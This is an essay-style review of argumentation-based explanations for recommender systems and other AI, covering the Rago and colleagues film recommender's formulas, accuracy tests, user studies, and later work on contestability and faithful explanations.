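A change that corrects one film's rating may make others less accurate. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that giving directors less weight could lower the ratings of films the user would love, and expect further feedback to correct this. Imperial College London's project page, *Recommender System*, omits this caveat and describes future recommendations as "guaranteed to be more suited" to each user's preferences, a claim that neither the formulas nor the 2018 experiments support.

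### The redesigned recommender

In 2020 Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues wrote in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* that the 2018 system could not guarantee *fluid monotonicity*, their name for the behaviour they wanted from feedback. This property requires that if one argument attacks or supports another, raising the first argument's rating raises the second's, and lowering the first lowers the second. It is "fluid" because a supporter becomes an attacker when its rating falls below zero, and further falls continue to lower the other argument's rating.

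One reason for the failure is visible in the 2018 definitions, which allow weights of 0. An actor can then support a film in the graph although no change to the actor's rating would affect the film. The redesign requires every type weight and the collaborative weight to be above 0. It also removes similar users' direct effect on a film, so their ratings now reach it only through its aspects:

P(film) = Σ μₜ · averageₜ / Σ μₜ

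This removes the gap that caused weak balance to fail. The redesign also drops neutralisation, because Rago and colleagues didn't need it for feedback. Neutral aspects still dilute the averages, but users can no longer see that part of the calculation.

The tutorial uses *Breakfast at Tiffany's* as its example. The user has rated *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. From these ratings the system predicts 1 for Audrey Hepburn, 0.2 for drama and −0.8 for romance, so the two genres average −0.3. With a weight of 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres, the film's predicted rating is (0.5 · 1 − 0.8 · 0.3) / 1.3 = 0.2. The written explanation is that the user would like the film for its actors, because the system inferred from *My Fair Lady* that the user likes Hepburn. If the user lowers the drama rating to −1, the film's predicted rating falls to about −0.17.

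Rago and colleagues sketch a proof of fluid monotonicity in two cases. When an aspect's rating rises, the average for its type rises, and so does the film's rating. When a film's rating rises, it raises one of the two averages used to calculate each unrated aspect's rating. The proof for aspects is sound, but the proof for films doesn't cover the case where a user rates a film for the first time. The film then moves from the "others" average to the "own" average, and both can change.

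A user's reply that they dislike a film can raise the predicted rating of an actor in it, although Rago and colleagues state that this reply, one of the options in the redesigned conversation, always lowers the actor's rating. For example, three films might share an actor. The user has rated one of them −0.3, similar users' opinions of the other two are 1 and 0.9, and the collaborative weight is 1, so the actor's predicted rating is (−0.3 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.325. The system explains that similar users liked the film with the opinion of 1, and the user replies that they dislike it, which the system records as −0.1. The user's own average rises to −0.2, the others' average falls to 0.9, and the actor's rating rises to 0.35. The guarantee holds if the user had already rated the film and is only changing that rating.

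They claim less for type weights than they did in 2018. They now say that reducing a weight makes that type's contribution to any unrated film smaller, but not that the film's rating falls. They could have claimed more for the film under discussion. When a user objects to a recommendation, the redesigned system names the type with the highest average before weighting. That average can't be below the film's predicted rating, so reducing the type's weight lowers the rating, or leaves it unchanged if all the types have the same average. In the invented film above, the system would name the actors instead of the directors, and the user's reply would lower the film's rating as intended. The ratings of other films may still rise.

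### Accuracy

The 2018 recommender's accuracy matters because explaining a poor prediction is of limited use, and it looked much better in the first test than in later ones. Rago and colleagues first tested the recommender on 528 films from a Netflix dataset, with about 260,000 ratings. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one star of the user's rating. This standard is generous, because a system that predicted four stars for every film would be right whenever a user gave three, four or five.

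The system scored between 93.3% and 94.9%, depending on the data split. Six standard methods, including nearest neighbours and matrix factorisation, scored between 83.4% and 88.2%. The tests covered users who had rated fewer than 10 or 20 films, after the system had seen 5, 7 or 10 of their ratings.

For the 2020 paper, Rago and colleagues reran the old system on the same films with a different split. They held back 30 ratings from each user who had rated more than 30 films, and 10 from each user who had rated between 10 and 30. They also measured similarity by users' film ratings instead of their genre preferences. The old system now scored 77%, the redesign 86%, and the same six rivals 84% to 88%.

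They attribute the difference from 2018 to the larger number of test ratings. A larger test gives a more precise score, but that alone wouldn't lower the score by 16 points or more, and the rivals' scores hardly changed. The kind of user in the test and the new similarity measure are more likely causes. The chapter, published the same year, still calls the 2018 system's accuracy competitive with the state of the art. That description fits the redesign better, although the redesign scored 77% on the larger of two further film datasets, slightly below all six rivals.

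The old system also had the largest errors when Zhong and Negre (2024), in *When factorization meets argumentation*, compared it with other recommenders on two datasets: Yelp reviews of bars and restaurants, and usage data from Frappé, an app recommender. On Yelp, its root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, was 1.40, compared with 1.10 to 1.18 for the other methods. The comparison was somewhat harsh, because Zhong and Negre gave the old system fixed weights while their own model learned its weights from the data.

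Zhong and Negre's model keeps attacks, supports and neutralisations, but learns each user's rating of each aspect and the importance of each type. The type weights mattered little, since making them equal for everyone raised the error on Yelp only from 1.1033 to 1.1035. The model builds a separate graph for each user and item, in which every aspect points directly to the item. The system no longer has to prune a large graph to find an explanation, but it loses the chain of reasons. It could show a user that drama counted against *Catch Me If You Can*, but it couldn't use *Moulin Rouge* to explain why, because that film would not be in the graph.

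## Do the explanations help users, and does the method work beyond films?

Accurate predictions don't guarantee useful explanations, so Rago and colleagues also tested the redesigned recommender on people in 2020. They asked 75 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to rate up to 70 films each. Those who rated enough films then saw three the system predicted they would like and three it predicted they would dislike. Only the 51 people who disagreed with a prediction received explanations. Of the rest, 23 had rated too few films or had no disagreement, and one gave nonsensical answers.

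Each of the 51 participants saw two of three kinds of explanation. The first was a table of up to three aspects of the film, such as actors or genres, with their predicted ratings. The second was a short text that gave one chain of reasons, from a type of aspect to a particular aspect and then to another film. The third was a conversation that gave the same chain one step at a time, as the user asked for it. 32 people compared the table with the text, and 19 compared the text with the conversation.

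Before and after the first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. The correct one was that it used their own ratings and those of similar users to infer how much they liked aspects of films. Significantly more people chose it after the explanation (p < .001), with little difference between the three formats. Trust also rose (p = .017), but the reported test statistic implies a fairly small average rise, about a third of a standard deviation of the individual changes. Yet people did not feel that they understood the system any better (p > .547).

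The gain in understanding is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on participants judging their own understanding. But the text explanation used phrases such as "it inferred that you like", which are close to the wording of the correct option. Participants could have matched the phrases without being able to predict what the system would do next. No group answered the questions twice without seeing an explanation, so some of the change could also have come from answering a second time.

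The rise in trust is harder to interpret, since every explanation concerned a prediction the participant had just rejected. It is welcome if people learned that the system is usually sound and easy to correct, but less so if a fluent explanation made a mistake seem more acceptable. Rago and colleagues did not measure whether people became better at telling good predictions from bad ones. They also did not test the feedback with users, leaving that for later and relying on the proofs that it would move ratings in the right direction.

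Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and they preferred the text to the conversation. Some explained that they wanted all the information at once. Still, 18 of the 19 people who saw the conversation took two or more turns. Participants were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to favour whatever was quickest to read, and 19 people are too few for a firm conclusion. The clearest finding was that preferences differed, and few people chose "no preference".

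In *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (2021), Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues varied the explanations further and found the same diversity, along with a general preference for more information. These findings support the chapter's case for drawing many formats from one graph, but they don't show which format a given user should get.

### Hotels and cancer risk

A study of hotel recommendations gives better evidence that interaction helps. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, randomly assigned 170 Mechanical Turk workers to different versions of one system. All participants could open a summary of the positive and negative comments about a hotel. In the more interactive version, they could also ask what guests had reported about a feature, such as the room, and then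 narrow the question. Participants rated the system from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Less interactive | More interactive | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 3.92 | 4.17 | yes |
| Helpfulness in choosing | 3.91 | 4.11 | yes |
| Trust | 3.86 | 4.05 | yes |
| Understanding why hotels were recommended | 4.02 | 4.08 | no |

The gains are small, and only 48% of the people with the extra options used any. The format of the summary (text, table or bar chart) made no significant difference overall. In a doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, Hernandez Bocanegra (2022) reports that typed conversations can also improve ratings, including those for transparency.

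These results do not necessarily contradict the film study. Hotel users started with a summary and could ask for more, while film users with the conversational version had to ask for information that the text version gave immediately. A sensible design would give the main reasons first and let users ask about the rest of the graph. But the hotel explanations used a different kind of argument model, built from claims, evidence and rebuttals, so the hotel study tests interaction rather than the chapter's weighted graphs.

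In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested two methods of explaining the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Both methods use *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its importance. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Occlusion-1 is simpler. It resets one input to a healthy baseline and measures how much the prediction changes. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text.

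Both groups felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text better than the SHAP chart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.55 for the text and 5.62 for the chart, and the students rated theirs at 6.73 and 6.18. The Occlusion-1 chart had no significant advantage over the SHAP chart, which suggests that much of the difference came from using text instead of a chart. The public also trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more.

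Participants also had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. They did no better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP, and only the students shown Occlusion-1 did reliably better than chance. Participants therefore felt that they understood one explanation better, but their test results didn't show it. In the film study, by contrast, people's knowledge improved without their feeling that it had. A designer who measures only actual understanding or only perceived understanding could easily choose the wrong explanation.

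The result is also a warning for anyone improving the recommender's charts. A chart of how much each aspect changes the prediction would work much like Occlusion-1, which people still misread. In one example, the six listed effects add up to about 108 percentage points, although the patient's total risk is 31.9%. Each effect is correct by itself, but the effects overlap, so a reader who treats them as shares of the risk will be badly misled.

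### Schedules, past cases and Bayesian classifiers

"Explanation via Machine Arguing" briefly lists three other applications by the Imperial group. They are useful tests of whether the method works beyond films because their nodes and edges come from quite different kinds of system.

The first explains schedules. *Argumentative XAI*, a 2021 survey by Čyras, Rago and colleagues, describes a graph in which each argument assigns one job to one machine and attacks represent the constraints. A schedule is a set of these arguments, and an attack between two members of the set reveals a fault. Suppose one machine has jobs of two and five hours, and another has a single job of three hours. The work takes seven hours, but swapping the five-hour and three-hour jobs reduces this to five. The graph represents this possible improvement as an attack, which the system can turn into advice to swap the jobs.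 The group also applied the method to nurses' rosters.

The second predicts an outcome from past cases. For example, a shop might accept returned goods by default. It once refused a late return, but accepted one that was late and faulty. The refusal attacks the default, and the more specific faulty case attacks the refusal. If a new return is late and faulty, the default is accepted because the faulty case defends it. If the new return is only late, the faulty case doesn't apply, so the refusal defeats the default. The prediction comes from the grounded extension, the cautious set of accepted arguments, and the attacks can be presented as a dispute. *Explanations by Arbitrated Argumentative Dispute* extends the idea to decisions made by people, with two fictitious opponents arguing over the outcome. Other work by the group uses orderings of examples to classify tables, text and images.

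The third explains Bayesian network classifiers, which use probabilities to infer a category from several inputs. Its graphs have two kinds of support. One marks an input that would change the classification if it alone changed, and the other marks an input that could do so after other inputs changed. If either a fever or a cough is enough to diagnose flu, a fever is decisive when the patient has no cough. When the patient has both, neither is decisive alone, but each could become decisive if the other went away. Users can learn what would have to be different to change the classification without reading probabilities.

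These cases support the claim that argument graphs can represent many kinds of system, but they are weaker evidence for a single method. Each case needed its own definition of an argument and an attack, and the explanations depend mostly on those definitions.

### Neural networks

The chapter left opaque systems such as deep neural networks to future work. Translating a single artificial neuron into arguments is simple. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve. A positive weight can be read as a support and a negative weight as an attack. For example, a neuron with a logistic curve and no bias term outputs 0.5 without inputs. A supporting input of 1 with weight 2 raises the output to 0.88, and adding an attacking input of 1 with weight −1 lowers it to 0.73. The network itself determines how strengths are calculated, as the recommender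 did.

It is hard to make a useful explanation from thousands of neurons that have no obvious names. Čyras and colleagues describe *deep argumentative explanations*, which connect inputs to outputs through intermediate parts of the network, such as the filters in an image classifier. A later method, SpArX, simplifies the network before translating it into an argument graph. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues class both approaches as mechanistic, meaning they describe how a network reaches an output as well as which inputs mattered. But simplifying the network makes the graph a less accurate description of the original, even though it is easier to read.

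### Language models and the right to object

Another way to apply the method is to have a large language model write the arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a model to build an argumentation framework around a claim, then apply formal rules to reach a decision. ArgRAG does something similar with evidence retrieved from documents. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) say that in both systems the language model supplies the graph and a deterministic program computes the verdict. Users can add, remove, strengthen or weaken arguments and see what changes.

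Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate this with a drug recommendation. One argument is that the patient's symptoms match a disease, and another is that the drug treats it effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument about effectiveness. This may reverse the recommendation, depending on the semantics and on which argument the contraindication attacks. In an invented scoring of this example with DF-QuAD, the chapter's rule for calculating strengths, the recommendation starts at 0.5, the symptom match at 0.6, the effectiveness at 0.8 and the contraindication at 0.9.

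| The contraindication attacks | Effectiveness | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| effectiveness only | 0.08 | 0.816 |
| the recommendation only | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| both | 0.08 | 0.366 |

If the system recommends any drug that scores above 0.5, only the last version prevents the recommendation. Attacking effectiveness alone cannot prevent it, however strong the contraindication, because the matching symptoms still support the drug. The system would therefore keep recommending the drug if a physician raised a valid objection but attached it to the wrong argument.

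The wider aim is *contestability*, the ability of people to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Leofante and colleagues note that European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. They argue that a contestable system has to explain its decisions, receive grounds for an objection, interact with the person objecting and correct any fault the objection establishes. Most explanation methods do only the first of these.

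In an example from Leofante and colleagues, a bank refuses loans to applicants without continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A feature-attribution method could show an applicant that the break mattered. An explanation that included the rule would also let the applicant object that the rule penalises parental leave. Leofante and colleagues want systems that can respond by changing the rule. The film recommender allows more limited challenges, since users can correct ratings and weights but can't contest the decision to average a film's actors.

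Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that current tests involving language models mostly cover separate tasks and reveal little about long exchanges with people. Checking and correcting a graph could take longer than making the decision unaided, and people could trust generated arguments more than the evidence justifies.

### Does the graph match the computation?

Users can find a graph persuasive even if it doesn't describe what the system did. The chapter presents its graphs as faithful to the recommender, but Čyras and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the chapter, later classed both versions as *approximate* because the graph doesn't capture the whole model. For example, the 2018 version has no edge for the direct effect of similar users. An inaccurate graph is particularly harmful in a system that invites objections, since users may spend their effort correcting something that had little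 effect.

Toni and others have replied by making *descriptive accuracy* a formal requirement, which means that an explanation's contents must correspond to the system's inner workings. They developed it for probabilistic classifiers, where the calculations are explicit enough to check. The survey's *complete* explanations meet a similar standard. For example, the scheduling graphs come with proofs that they identify the intended faults. Čyras and colleagues also include a graph of web pages and links whose strengths equal the scores from PageRank, Google's original method of ranking pages.

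This is a good reply where such a proof exists, but the proof has to cover the words users see as well as the graph. The film-review system calculates its score directly from its graph, yet its spoken answer leaves out the critics' votes on the film itself. In the language-model systems, the graph accurately shows how the program reached its verdict, but not why the model produced those arguments or scored them as it did.

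Cynthia Rudin went further in a 2019 paper, urging people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. Rudin also disputed the assumption that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

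Rago and colleagues cited Rudin in the 2020 recommender paper, and their system fits Rudin's argument for interpretable models fairly well. It predicts ratings by taking averages that a person can check, and its accuracy is close to its rivals' on two of three datasets. Rudin's argument favours systems like this, and those built on arguments from the start, over graphs extracted from opaque networks. It is a weaker objection to the scheduling method, which only needs to explain why a finished schedule is good or bad, not how the software found it. For open-ended work with text, there may be no interpretable model of similar ability. Having a program that people can inspect make the final decision, instead of a language model, partly follows Rudin's advice.

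### What do the strengths measure?

Prakken's objection would apply even to a graph that matched the computation exactly. Prakken insists that researchers distinguish three kinds of strength: persuasive power, success in a live discussion, and *logical strength*, or how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. Prakken argues that most of the principles proposed for gradual semantics fail for strength in discussion. For instance, DF-QuAD leaves an argument at its base score if nothing in the graph attacks or supports it, but in a live discussion the same argument might be weak because anyone could easily think of an objection.

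This objection does little to undermine the recommender's predicted ratings. The node for an actor represents the claim that the user likes that actor, and its strength is a predicted rating. It has no premises to assess and doesn't have to be defended in a debate. The rating is good if it matches the user's taste, and the principles are useful if they describe how ratings affect one another. But the objection weakens the claim that the system reasons as people do when they argue.

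The film-review system's explanations are harder to check. The system calculates a strength for "acting" by combining critics' votes on the acting with votes on individual actors, and there is no independent measure of what that strength should be. Cocarascu and colleagues could compare the film's final score with Rotten Tomatoes, but they had no similar check on the strengths inside the graph, which determine the reasons users receive.

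The objection matters most for language models, whose nodes often contain real arguments. In the drug example, matching symptoms are a reason to prescribe the drug only if the drug works, so the two supporters are premises of one argument. Treating them as separate kept the recommendation at 0.816 after the case for effectiveness had collapsed. If they formed a single argument with a base score of 0.6, the same attack would reduce that argument to 0.06 and the recommendation to 0.53, close to its starting value.
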